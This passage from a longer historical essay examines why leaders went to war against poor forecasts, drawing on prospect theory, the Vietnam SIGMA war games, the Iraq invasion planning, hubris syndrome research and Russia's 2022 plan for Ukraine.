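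The army knew much less about the United States. Its leaders were preoccupied with China and the Soviet Union and, as Record notes, had never seriously assessed America as an enemy. They considered a war with the United States the navy's business and saw no need to worry unless the navy said outright that it could not win. Like Kennedy with the Joint Chiefs, they took the lack of a clear objection as reassurance.

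The navy's hopes depended on American public opinion. According to a paper for the conference of 6 September, it was "well-nigh impossible" to expect the United States to surrender, but American opinion might change if Japan won great victories in South-East Asia or if Germany defeated Britain. Japan would meanwhile fortify the islands of the western Pacific, so that the Americans would suffer heavy losses taking each one. Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa described the Americans as a nation of immigrants without unity, who would lose the will to fight after one severe blow.

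The vote on conscription shows that Americans really were divided, but the attack on Pearl Harbor united them in favour of war. The attack improved Japan's chances in the first battles but made the United States less likely ever to settle. Planners who considered these effects separately could easily miss the connection. Yamamoto had seen part of the problem, since he expected the Americans to keep fighting for as long as Japan was ahead.

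In the September paper, Japan's leaders said only that they could not "exclude the possibility" of a change in American opinion. Such cautious wording suggests that they did not overrate their chances. They had no good reason to expect the war to end on acceptable terms and seem to have made little effort to find one.

### Prospect theory and the choice between losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, may explain why leaders would accept such poor odds. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually what they already have or think they are entitled to. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they face a sure loss.

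In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 80 per cent of subjects preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the choice was between losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The average loss from the gamble was 3,200, so they accepted a larger average loss for a chance of losing nothing.

In a later version of the theory, the value that a typical person puts on a change of *x* is:

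*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss

Suppose that keeping its conquests is worth 100 to a government, giving them up peacefully is worth 50, and losing a war is worth 0. Someone who compares averages should fight if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. A leader who regards the conquests as already the nation's own sees peace as a sure loss of 50 and war as a gamble on losing either nothing or 100, and by the formula will fight if the chance of success is above 46 per cent. A leader who has already accepted that the conquests must go sees war as a chance to gain 50 or lose 50, and will want a chance of success of at least 69 per cent.

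These two leaders differ only in their reference points. According to the theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities, which would make a remote chance of victory even more attractive.

Japan's leaders seem to have regarded their conquests as already theirs. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's Privy Council, argued that giving in would throw away what Japan had won from China and Russia since the 1890s and the benefits of seizing Manchuria in 1931. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, applies prospect theory to the Japanese army and argues that the army's choice is impossible to explain if Japan was a rational decision-maker.

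The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Record discusses, thought Japan's decision to fight was rational. Japanese leaders held 56 liaison conferences between April and December 1941 and agonised over what Sagan called "two repugnant alternatives". If they valued peace without the conquests at 10 instead of 50, it was rational to fight if their chance of victory was above 10 per cent, even without the distortions that prospect theory describes. Sagan's explanation and prospect theory both assume that the leaders found submission intolerable. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what the same leaders would have chosen from a different reference point.

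Japan's leaders may also have exaggerated how bad peace would be. The September paper said that if Japan made concessions, the United States was "sure to demand more and more". The Americans had demanded that Japan leave China and Indochina, and Japanese leaders feared that they would next have to give up Manchuria, Korea and Formosa. Further demands were possible, but the leaders treated them as certain, which is a form of overprecision.

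### The SIGMA games and George Ball's warnings

In 1964 South Vietnam, an American ally, was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. Many American officials wanted to stop that support through "graduated pressure". The United States would begin with limited bombing of the North, and they hoped the North's leaders would back down to avoid something worse.

The Pentagon tested strategies of this kind in the SIGMA war games, which it ran from 1962 to 1967. The April 1964 game had three teams of about 15 players, one for the United States and South Vietnam, one for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and one for China, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Each team read a scenario and submitted its military and political moves, as a panel explained in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024). A control group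 of experts then decided the results and updated the scenario for the next round.

A second war game in September included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The American side destroyed every North Vietnamese target on its original list, but troops from the North kept moving south. North Vietnam's largely agricultural economy could survive the loss of its few factories.

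Schneider and Ganz (2024) found in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games consistently predicted a long, costly war that bombing could not win. The games also predicted mass protests and a force of more than 500,000 American troops. The United States had about that many in Vietnam by the end of 1967, according to the Hoover Institution.

Some of the games' reputation for foresight is undeserved. In the September game, marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the actual landing. But the staff had written the landing into the opening scenario, so it was an assumption rather than a result. By the end of the game, the United States was bombing China and facing a Chinese division in Laos, neither of which happened. An official reading the report in 1964 could not have known which parts would come true.

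George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, used the war games to argue against the war. He asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks on the North after a game had shown that they would not work. Ball had already warned Kennedy that the United States could end up with 300,000 men in Vietnam. In an interview published by Columbia University, he recalled that Kennedy called him "crazier than hell".

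In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) told President Johnson on 1 July 1965 that nobody could assure him of beating the Viet Cong, however many troops he sent. He warned that once the United States had suffered heavy casualties, it could not stop without humiliation, and he thought humiliation more likely than success. He proposed keeping the force at its authorised level of 72,000 and negotiating a coalition government that included the Viet Cong's political organisation (Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*).

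In a later *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, Ball predicted that sustained bombing would probably lead to war with China. The United States bombed the North for years, but that war did not happen.

### Escalating to avoid defeat

Many officials who supported escalation were pessimistic too. On 27 January 1965 Bundy told the president that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw two alternatives to existing policy. One was to use more military power, which they leaned towards. The other was to negotiate, as a way of "salvaging what little can be preserved" (The 60s at 50, *Wednesday January 27 1965 Vietnam memo*, 2015). In February, Bundy put the odds that sustained bombing would succeed at between 25 and 75 per cent, and said it would be worthwhile even if it failed.

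In a 1964 memorandum that H. R. McMaster described to the Hoover panel, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior aides, argued that fighting and losing in Vietnam could still be worthwhile because the world would at least see that the United States had done its best. He compared the United States to a good doctor treating a patient with an incurable disease.

Mark Moyar, another historian on the panel, said that President Johnson probably understood better than McNamara that the war would be long and bloody and would lose him political support. Johnson chose to fight because he thought leaving would be worse. Many officials believed that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow, perhaps as far as Indonesia and Japan.

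Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that successive presidents received realistic reports, seldom expected a clear victory, and did roughly the minimum that seemed necessary to avoid losing, because each believed that a communist victory would do too much damage abroad and at home. In their view, the American government carried out its policy of not losing, and its mistake was the policy itself rather than a failure to process information.

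The example from earlier sections shows why such a president might ignore good forecasts. As before, victory is worth 100 and fighting costs 40 whatever the result. The table varies the values of withdrawal and defeat:

| View of losing | Value of withdrawal | Value of defeat, before the cost of fighting | Chance of victory needed to justify war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing after a war is much worse than leaving early | −50 | −100 | Above 45% |
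| Losing is equally bad either way | −100 | −100 | Above 20% |
| Losing after a good effort is less damaging | −100 | −60 | Any chance above zero |

Ball held the view in the top row, and McNaughton's memorandum fits the bottom one. With McNaughton's values, even a forecast of a 5 per cent chance of victory would not be a reason to stay out. The dispute was therefore mainly about how bad losing would be. Ball knew this, and wrote that officials had greatly exaggerated the harm a compromise would do.

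In *Overconfidence and War*, Dominic Johnson argues instead that positive illusions substantially influenced American policy in Vietnam, leading officials to overestimate themselves, underestimate their adversary and fight against unreasonable odds. Officials' private pessimism is a serious problem for this argument if the illusion means expecting victory, but less of a problem if it means overestimating how much control the United States would have over the war.

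There is good evidence for an illusion of control. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also an official, argued that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, would respond to bombing like the "reasonable man" of English law. McNamara hoped until late 1965 that the North would limit its forces if the United States did, but the North was sending in large numbers of troops. He welcomed the optimistic reports of Leon Gouré, a RAND Corporation analyst who claimed that bombing could weaken the Viet Cong without angering villagers. Many of Gouré's colleagues disagreed.

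Gelb and Betts explain President Johnson's refusal to leave Vietnam better than the theory of positive illusions does, but the theory helps to explain why his advisers thought they could fight a limited war there. Written doubts are imperfect evidence of pessimism, because they give an adviser some protection if the policy fails. But McNaughton's memorandum went beyond doubts and treated failure as an acceptable result.

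### Winning battles and breaking the enemy's will

Japan's naval leaders were realistic about the early battles. Japanese forces took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies within months. The navy then lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942, as the six months of victories that Yamamoto had promised were ending. American officials were less consistent in their judgments about Vietnam. The US Army kept the North Vietnamese from taking South Vietnam's cities, but McNamara had not expected to face so many of their soldiers, and Ball doubted that foreign troops could win a guerrilla war in the jungle.

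Both governments misjudged the enemy's will, although neither was uniformly confident. Japanese leaders hoped that the Americans would tire, and American leaders hoped that North Vietnam would decide the war was not worth the destruction. Some officials in each government knew better. Yamamoto and Nagano had spent years in the United States. RAND researchers had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and found that they were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonial rulers. When McNaughton heard the findings, he said that if they were true, the United States was fighting on the wrong side.

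A leader can bet that an enemy will tire without being biased. Ho Chi Minh made the same bet about the United States as Japan had, and he was right. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in South-East Asia, told the Hoover panel that Ho knew he could not defeat the United States and planned to fight until it left. Vietnam mattered far more to his side than to the Americans, whereas Japan had given the United States a strong reason to keep fighting by attacking its territory. A government can estimate an enemy's will partly by comparing what each side stands to lose, and neither Tokyo nor Washington seems to have done this carefully.

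### Why the forecasts did not change the decisions

Some forecasts may not have reached President Johnson. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the SIGMA results got past McNamara. However, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reported that Johnson probably read the conclusions of a State Department study that included a war game. In any case, he had Ball's memorandum, which made much the same argument, so poor communication cannot fully explain his choice.

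Officials could also find reasons to reject the games. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, thought they gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they overrated human emotion. LeMay had a point, because the games had mostly tested graduated pressure. Their results did not show that the strategy he and the other Joint Chiefs wanted, a much heavier attack from the start, would also fail. By 1965 the games also came too late. One began on 26 July, two days before the president announced that he was sending more troops.

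In Japan nobody had clear authority to act on a forecast of defeat. The prime minister could not give orders to the armed forces, and ultranationalists and young officers had assassinated several politicians who tried to restrain them. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's book on the decision, reports her finding that the complicated system of conferences left nobody feeling responsible for starting the war. Admirals could privately expect defeat while each waited for someone else to say that Japan should not fight.

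The forecasts also described the dangers of war but no peace that leaders could accept. Robert H. Johnson, who led the State Department study, admitted that his committee could suggest no other strategy that might prevent a communist victory. Policymakers felt they had no alternative because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to a communist takeover. Japan's leaders likewise had forecasts of defeat if they went to war and of running out of oil if they did not.

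Ball offered an alternative, but President Johnson rejected it because he thought losing South Vietnam would do more harm than Ball expected. South Vietnam fell in 1975, after the war had killed more than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese. Communists also took power in Laos and Cambodia, but not in Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia. Historians still disagree about whether those three countries would have been as safe if the United States had left ten years earlier.

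## The invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the idea of hubris syndrome

On 20 March 2003 the United States and its allies, chiefly Britain, invaded Iraq to overthrow its president, Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush's main public reason was that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons and might acquire nuclear ones, but the invaders found no stockpiles. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks. They then faced an insurgency and a civil war, and about 140,000 were still in the country in early 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service.

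American leaders were right to expect a quick defeat of Iraq's army, but wrong to expect that they could then hand a stable country to a new Iraqi government and leave. Saddam doubted that the Americans would come to Baghdad at all. In 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist at Duke University, offered a medical explanation for such errors. They proposed that holding power can change a leader's personality, and judged that it had changed both Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair.

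### The forecast of victory and the forecast of withdrawal

The American military's existing plan for war with Iraq called for more than 380,000 troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted far fewer. General Tommy Franks, who would command the invasion, gave Bush a plan for 275,000 in December 2001. By April 2002 he was proposing to start with 180,000 and build up to 250,000. *Iraq War Plan Assumed Only 5,000 U.S. Troops Still There* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) traces these changes and reproduces slides that Franks's planners prepared for briefings in 2002. Franks answered "Absolutely" when Bush asked him in September 2002 whether they could win.

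Rumsfeld said in February 2003 that the war might last six days or six weeks and that he doubted it would last six months. He was right about the invasion. Baghdad fell after three weeks, and about 140 Americans had died by the start of May. In *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the army's own history, Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues explain that leaders kept the force small because they believed that new technology put American forces a generation ahead of Iraq's and assumed that many Iraqis would welcome the Americans. The belief about technology held up well in battle.

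The planners were much less realistic about what would follow. In August 2002 they assumed that a credible provisional government would exist before the invasion, and that Iraqi soldiers would stay in their barracks instead of fighting. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* describes a slide that showed American ground forces falling from 270,000 to 5,000 by December 2006. The Washington Times (2006) counted about 135,000 American troops in Iraq that month, and Salon's *The Pentagon plan for Iraq* (2007) put the number at about 140,000.

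The slide alone is weak evidence of what anyone believed, because its title called the figures "notional" and the planners elsewhere listed the length of the occupation as unknown. But Franks acted as though he expected a quick exit. On 16 April 2003 he told his commanders to be ready to start withdrawing within 60 days, and said that about 30,000 troops might remain by September, according to a press account quoted by This Modern World. The Pentagon then cancelled the deployment of another division. History News Network's *Occupation Plan for Iraq Faulted in Army History* reports that Franks also handed Iraq to a short-staffed headquarters under a newly promoted general, over the objections of the army's vice chief of staff.

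Officials made similar mistakes about costs. Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, suggested in September 2002 that the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, thought that was far too high and later estimated $50 billion to $60 billion. In April 2003 Andrew Natsios, the head of the government's aid agency, said that American taxpayers would pay $1.7 billion towards reconstruction.

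| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the invasion | Days or weeks, probably not six months | Three weeks to take Baghdad |
| US troops in Iraq, September 2003 | About 30,000 | Still more than 100,000 |
| US troops in Iraq, December 2006 | 5,000 | 135,000 to 140,000 |
| Cost of the war | $50 billion to $60 billion | About $815 billion by 2014 |
| US spending on reconstruction | $1.7 billion | About $60 billion |

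Daniels estimated the cost of a short war, and his figure was too low mainly because the war lasted longer. Even Lindsey's upper estimate was only a quarter of the eventual cost.

The plan for a small force also made little sense given the administration's belief that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Battle and Blanton quote a history of the invasion by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, who point out that the force was too small to secure Iraq's borders or the hundreds of suspected weapons sites. If Saddam had possessed the weapons, terrorists might have carried them off. Faulty intelligence about the weapons therefore cannot explain why Bush accepted this plan, though it can help to explain why he wanted a war.

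### Who warned of what

In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, who held the command before Franks, ran a war game called Desert Crossing to explore what might follow Saddam's fall. The players assumed a force of 400,000 troops, and the game still ended in disorder. In August 2002 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told Bush that if he invaded he would become "the proud owner of 25 million people".

General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, gave the best-known warning when he told a Senate committee in February 2003 that the operation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly dismissed the estimate. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) cautions against treating Shinseki's estimate as the plan Bush should have followed. Shinseki was answering a senator who had voted against the war, and he had no direct responsibility for planning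 the war. The result of Desert Crossing also suggests that his number might not have been enough.

Intelligence analysts gave fuller warnings in two papers of January 2003. The National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), which the State Department had requested, predicted that building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. The analysts expected Iraqis to settle scores unless the occupiers stopped them, and thought that former members of the regime might wage a guerrilla war. They also expected Iran to seek influence and al-Qaeda to exploit the war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*, the distribution list for the warnings ran to 81 pages and included Bush's deputy national security adviser.

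A working group of the Council on Foreign Relations (2003) and the Baker Institute warned that month against counting on Iraqi oil to pay for rebuilding the country. The plan also depended on Iraqis' co-operation, but in late February the Defense Intelligence Agency (2003) listed gaps in its knowledge of their attitudes.

In 2007 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published an account of the council's papers. In the committee's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report on "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007), its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had plenty of warning but did not plan for what it was warned about. The leading Republican, Christopher Bond, replied that the committee had picked out the passages that looked important in retrospect. His objection had some merit, because the analysts had also predicted that terrorism would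 decline within three to five years after an initial rise, and it had not. Bush said that people had warned him of many things, "some of which happened, some of which didn't happen", and that he had weighed the risks.

In October 2002, Rumsfeld wrote a list of possible disasters that included finding no weapons and having to stay in Iraq for eight to ten years. American leaders therefore knew of the dangers, and groupthink in its simplest form, where nobody voices a doubt, does not fit this case.

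But a government that knowingly accepts a risk normally prepares for it. Senator Dianne Feinstein, quoted in The Nation, said the committee had found no evidence of proper preparation. A failure to prepare is better evidence of overconfidence than the warnings are, though it may also have had political motives. Asking Congress for hundreds of thousands of troops and hundreds of billions of dollars would have made the war harder to win support for, much as stockpiling for a long war would have been awkward for the Prussian War Ministry before 1914.

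Those motives explain less about what happened after the war began. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that defence officials at first denied there was an organised resistance. In Rayburn and colleagues' account, commanders kept transferring responsibility to Iraqi forces because they thought the insurgents mainly wanted foreign troops to leave. They recognised only in 2006 that Iraqis were fighting one another for power. By then the conflict had grown too large for a quick exit, and Bush began to look for a new strategy.

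### What Saddam Hussein expected

Saddam taped many of his meetings, and after his fall American researchers studied the tapes and captured papers and interviewed his ministers and generals. The main published result, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), is limited because captured officials had reason to blame everything on Saddam and the researchers had seen only part of the archive. The Institute for Defense Analyses reports that only 15 per cent of the captured documents had English translations by August 2006. The tapes are stronger evidence than the interviews because they record what Saddam said before he knew the outcome.

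Saddam Hussein thought France and Russia would prevent an invasion, partly because he had given them valuable contracts. If the Americans attacked anyway, he expected mostly bombing. He and his senior officials thought that, at worst, the Americans would occupy the south and leave him in power. He believed Americans could not bear casualties. They had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 soldiers, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. They had left Somalia after losing 19. In 1991, after driving Iraq out of Kuwait, they had stopped without overthrowing him.

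These events were real, and someone in Saddam's position could reasonably have thought they made an invasion less likely. But he gave little weight to how far the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American policy, or to the army gathering in Kuwait. He also counted survival as success. According to DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, he corrected his generals' assessment of the 1991 war, declaring it a victory because Iraq had stood up to 33 nations. Treating that defeat as a victory would lead a leader to overrate his chances in the next war.

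Saddam's preparations show that he meant what he said. He left the oilfields intact and did not flood the south, because he expected to need the oil and the roads after the war. He feared a coup or an uprising more than an invasion, so he organised his forces to watch one another. He barred the Republican Guard, his best troops, from Baghdad, and would not let the army have maps of the city. Commanders avoided meeting, even socially, so that the secret police would not suspect a plot. His fear of a revolt was sensible, since Iraq had a long history of coups and millions had risen against him in 1991. But the measures that protected him from his own officers left him almost defenceless against the Americans.

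His officers hid this weakness from him. In December 1995 General Raad Hamdani told a military conference that Iraq could not fight the Americans with tanks and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam angrily accused him of thinking like an American. The other speakers, who had planned to say something similar, changed their reports. Two days later the air force was due to report that it would be finished as a fighting force by the end of 1996, but it told Saddam that its strength would grow.

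Officers knew of a brigadier who had spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraq's. In December 2002 some Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about their readiness. His secretary met them first and told them they must make him happy, so they lied again. The people around Vladimir Putin were similarly silent before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

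Saddam made it even harder to learn the truth by forbidding his intelligence services to analyse American intentions, which he called his own speciality. On 30 March 2003, when American tanks were about a hundred miles from Baghdad, his government told France and Russia that it would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

Accurate reports would probably have improved Iraq's defences, but they might not have prevented the war. Saddam tried to avoid it by giving United Nations inspectors access in late 2002. By 17 March 2003, when Bush gave him 48 hours to leave the country, he had to choose between exile and fighting. A realistic dictator might still have fought, because exile offered little safety to a man with so many enemies.

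Saddam's plans do not explain the Americans' later troubles either. Woods, Lacey and Murray (2006), in *Saddam's Delusions*, found no national plan for a guerrilla war in the records they examined. The American planners correctly predicted an easy victory over his army, which was made easier by mistakes of his that they knew little about. They then misjudged the country once he no longer ruled it.

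### The proposal of hubris syndrome

Owen and Davidson set out their idea in the medical journal *Brain* in 2009. They listed 14 symptoms and proposed that a leader has hubris syndrome if at least three are present. At least one of the three must come from a group of five that do not appear among the criteria for any recognised personality disorder. Owen sorts the symptoms in an article for HuffPost:

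| Where else the symptom appears | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (unique to hubris syndrome) | Treating one's own interests as identical to the nation's; speaking of oneself in the third person or as the royal "we"; unshakeable belief that history or God will vindicate one; restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness; letting a moral vision replace attention to practicality, cost and outcome |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Seeing the world mainly as a place to use power and seek glory; acting in order to look good; excessive concern with image; messianic talk; excessive confidence in one's own judgement and contempt for advice; near-limitless belief in what one can achieve; feeling answerable only to history or God |
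| Antisocial personality disorder | Losing contact with reality, often while becoming isolated |
| Histrionic personality disorder | "Hubristic incompetence", in which things go wrong because the leader is too confident to attend to details |

Owen and Davidson call the syndrome acquired because it appears only after someone gains power, whereas other personality disorders begin by early adulthood. It usually fades when the person loses power. They thought the risk was greatest for leaders who have had overwhelming success, have held power for years and face few constraints. In an interview with The Psychologist, Owen described those affected as people without mental illness whose personalities had seemed normal.

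Owen and Davidson then used biographies and other published accounts to judge American presidents and British prime ministers in office since 1908. Among the 18 presidents, only George W. Bush met their standard. Four prime ministers did: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. Owen and Davidson found hubristic traits in several other leaders, including Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Nixon, but did not diagnose the syndrome in them.

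Chamberlain's case makes it harder to explain wars by the syndrome. He was far too confident that he could keep the peace with Hitler by negotiating. If his diagnosis is right, the syndrome can make a leader cling to any kind of policy, and something else has to explain why that policy is war.

### Problems with the diagnosis

Owen and Davidson judged each leader already knowing how events had turned out, which is also a weakness of Tetlock's study of groupthink. Hindsight is even part of the syndrome's definition, since a leader can show one of its symptoms, hubristic incompetence, only if things go wrong. That symptom therefore cannot explain why they went wrong. Owen had also led a party that opposed Thatcher's, so he was not a detached judge of her. A fairer test would give the judges anonymous accounts of leaders' behaviour that stopped before the outcome of their decisions.

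There was also no comparison group. To find out whether power causes these symptoms, researchers would need to score the same people before and after they took office, and also score similar politicians who never reached the top. Without these comparisons, researchers cannot rule out that ambitious and self-assured people are simply more likely to become prime minister. *Power and Autistic Traits* suggests a third possibility, that power strengthens existing tendencies.

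Bush fits the acquired pattern only roughly, because he ordered planning for the invasion in November 2001, just ten months after taking office, although the attacks of 11 September had loosened the constraints on him. Blair had been prime minister for almost six years by March 2003. Saddam had ruled since 1979, and his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, thought he had lost touch with reality during the 1990s. But Saddam was ruthless long before he had power, and much of his isolation came from what frightened officials told him.

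The threshold of three symptoms is low. Four leaders could each meet it without sharing any symptoms. Suppose judges found each of the 14 symptoms in one leader in ten, and the symptoms were unrelated. About 13 per cent of leaders would then qualify, which is close to the share that Owen and Davidson diagnosed. If slightly more generous judges found each symptom in one leader in five, 47 per cent would qualify. The number of diagnoses is therefore not evidence that the symptoms tend to occur together, as they must to form a syndrome.

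The 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome may well occur together, but perhaps only because most of them describe the same thing. Jean-Paul Selten, a psychiatrist, counts 12 of them as forms of grandiosity. Half the list also overlaps with narcissistic personality disorder. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, Owen (2010) recalled that he and Davidson had admitted in their article the year before that they did not know exactly how the two conditions are related. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* also describes the relationship as unsettled.

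Hubris syndrome does not appear in psychiatrists' diagnostic manuals. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, argues that a modified form of it should. He would classify it as a personality change after someone gains great power or success, not as a personality disorder. He would also require at least one sign of poor self-control, such as recklessness or a lack of planning, because he thinks arrogant people do little harm without poor self-control. This stricter definition would exclude leaders who are merely vain, but researchers would still have to show that power causes the change.

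Even a well-founded diagnosis might do little to help colleagues who want to stop a war. According to a psychiatric journal's review of Owen's book *In Sickness and in Power*, it is often hard to tell at the time whether hubristic behaviour amounts to mental illness. Colleagues may do better to ask whether a leader has a plan for the occupation, because they can check that without medical expertise.

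### Evidence from leaders' language

Peter Garrard, a neurologist, and colleagues looked for less subjective evidence in 2014. They analysed what three prime ministers had said in office: Thatcher and Blair, who had met Owen and Davidson's standard for hubris syndrome, and John Major, who governed between them and had not met it. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often as his time in office went on. Thatcher's and Blair's language became more complex, as measured by its unpredictability, during periods when others had described them as hubristic. Both also used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did.

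Transcripts are better evidence than biographies, because nobody wrote them to explain a failure. But three people are too few to separate the syndrome from other differences between them. Major led a divided party with a small majority, and may have had less reason to speak as "we". The gap in the use of "we" also existed throughout their time in office, including the start. This suggests a lasting difference in style, whereas an acquired syndrome should produce a change. Owen was one of Garrard's co-authors, so the study was not an independent test.

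*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* extends the method to the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. Studying more countries will help only if someone first identifies the affected leaders by other means, because a change in a leader's pronouns is not by itself evidence of the syndrome.

### Experiments on power and overconfidence

Experimenters, unlike biographers, can make some people feel powerful and compare them with others. Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) reported five experiments in *Power and overconfident decision-making*. In three, participants recalled a time when they had or lacked power. A fourth measured the power people had at work, and a fifth assigned people to high-power and low-power roles. People who felt powerful were too sure of the accuracy of their knowledge (overprecision) and lost money betting on it.

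The effect disappeared when powerful people were not thinking about their power, and when the experimenters made them feel incompetent in the area where they held it. A good mood did not explain the effect. These results suggest that a leader's confidence may vary with the setting, which fits poorly with the idea of a lasting change of personality.

Fast had earlier tested the illusion of control. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), participants predicted the result of a die roll and chose whether to roll the die themselves or let someone else do it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58 per cent of the low-power group. Rolling the die themselves did not hurt their chances, since nobody can steer a fair die, so the experiment shows a feeling of control rather than a bad decision.

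Nobody seems to have published a close replication of the 2012 experiments. The nearest independent support comes from *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), which reports four studies, including a survey in which co-workers rated how well professionals took advice. More powerful people took less advice, partly because they were more confident, and in the last study their final judgements were less accurate.

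Students who spend a few minutes recalling a time when they were in charge are a poor model of a president, who has staff, intelligence reports and months to think. But a president also holds power for years and is constantly reminded of it, so the experiments could understate power's effect as easily as exaggerate it. The advice-taking studies fit Bush's situation better than Saddam's. Bush had candid warnings and gave them too little weight. Experimenters give powerful and powerless people the same advice, whereas Saddam's power had changed the advice he received. He could have listened carefully to his generals and still believed that his army was ready.

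## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022. That day President Vladimir Putin told Pakistan's visiting prime minister, "It'll be over in a few weeks," according to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), an account based on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders. Russian troops gave up their advance on Kyiv, the capital, after about five weeks. By February 2026 the war had killed an estimated 400,000 Russian soldiers, and Russia had gained another 13 per cent of Ukraine's territory.

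Putin, like Saddam Hussein, had isolated himself among officials who feared him, and his forecast that Kyiv would fall quickly was badly wrong. But senior American and British officials made the same mistake, and they had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so the vanity of Russia's leaders cannot explain their error.

### The ten-day plan

Ukrainian forces captured copies of the orders given to a range of Russian units. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) used them to reconstruct Russia's invasion plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Two of the four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of their evidence is still secret, so they ask readers to treat the study as testimony. The orders are its strongest evidence because Russian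 officers wrote them before they knew the result.

The plan gave the army ten days to defeat Ukraine, and the government expected to annex the country by August. It had five main steps:

1. Destroy Ukraine's air defences and command posts with missiles and aircraft, while special units killed or captured its leaders.
2. Advance on Kyiv along both banks of the river Dnipro, with one group of forces from Belarus and another from western Russia. This was the main effort.
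3. Encircle the Ukrainian troops in the eastern region of Donbas, which would cut off about half the army, and send other forces from Crimea to take the south.
4. From the tenth day, clear up scattered resistance and support the Federal Security Service (FSB), the intelligence agency that would run the occupation.
5. Have a pro-Russian group in parliament ban resistance in the name of peace, and cut off electricity, water and money to regions that disobeyed.

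Russian planners assumed that Ukraine's leaders would flee or be captured, that most of the population was apathetic, and that the Russian army could beat the Ukrainian one. According to Russian estimates that a Western intelligence service obtained, Moscow expected only 10 per cent of Ukrainians, or 4 million people, to fight. Yet the planners allowed for only 40,000 additional Ukrainian troops. Zabrodskyi and colleagues infer that they were relying on moving too fast for Ukraine to mobilise.

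The plan looks less reckless given what the FSB was supposed to achieve first. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* that Russia had spent years recruiting agents throughout the Ukrainian state. These agents were to stop passing on orders and persuade local commanders that resistance would only get people killed. Russian officers also sent messages to every Ukrainian general urging them not to fight. A similar approach had worked in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea almost without resistance. It worked again at the Chornobyl nuclear plant, where the head of security advised the guards to surrender and the Russians took the site within two hours.

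Russia's planners prepared no alternative in case their agents in Ukraine failed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong, or that an independent team had tried to find faults in the plan.

### The first weeks

The invasion began with some success. The Russians deceived Ukraine about where the main attack would come, and north of Kyiv they outnumbered the defenders 12 to 1. In the south they took the cities of Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting.

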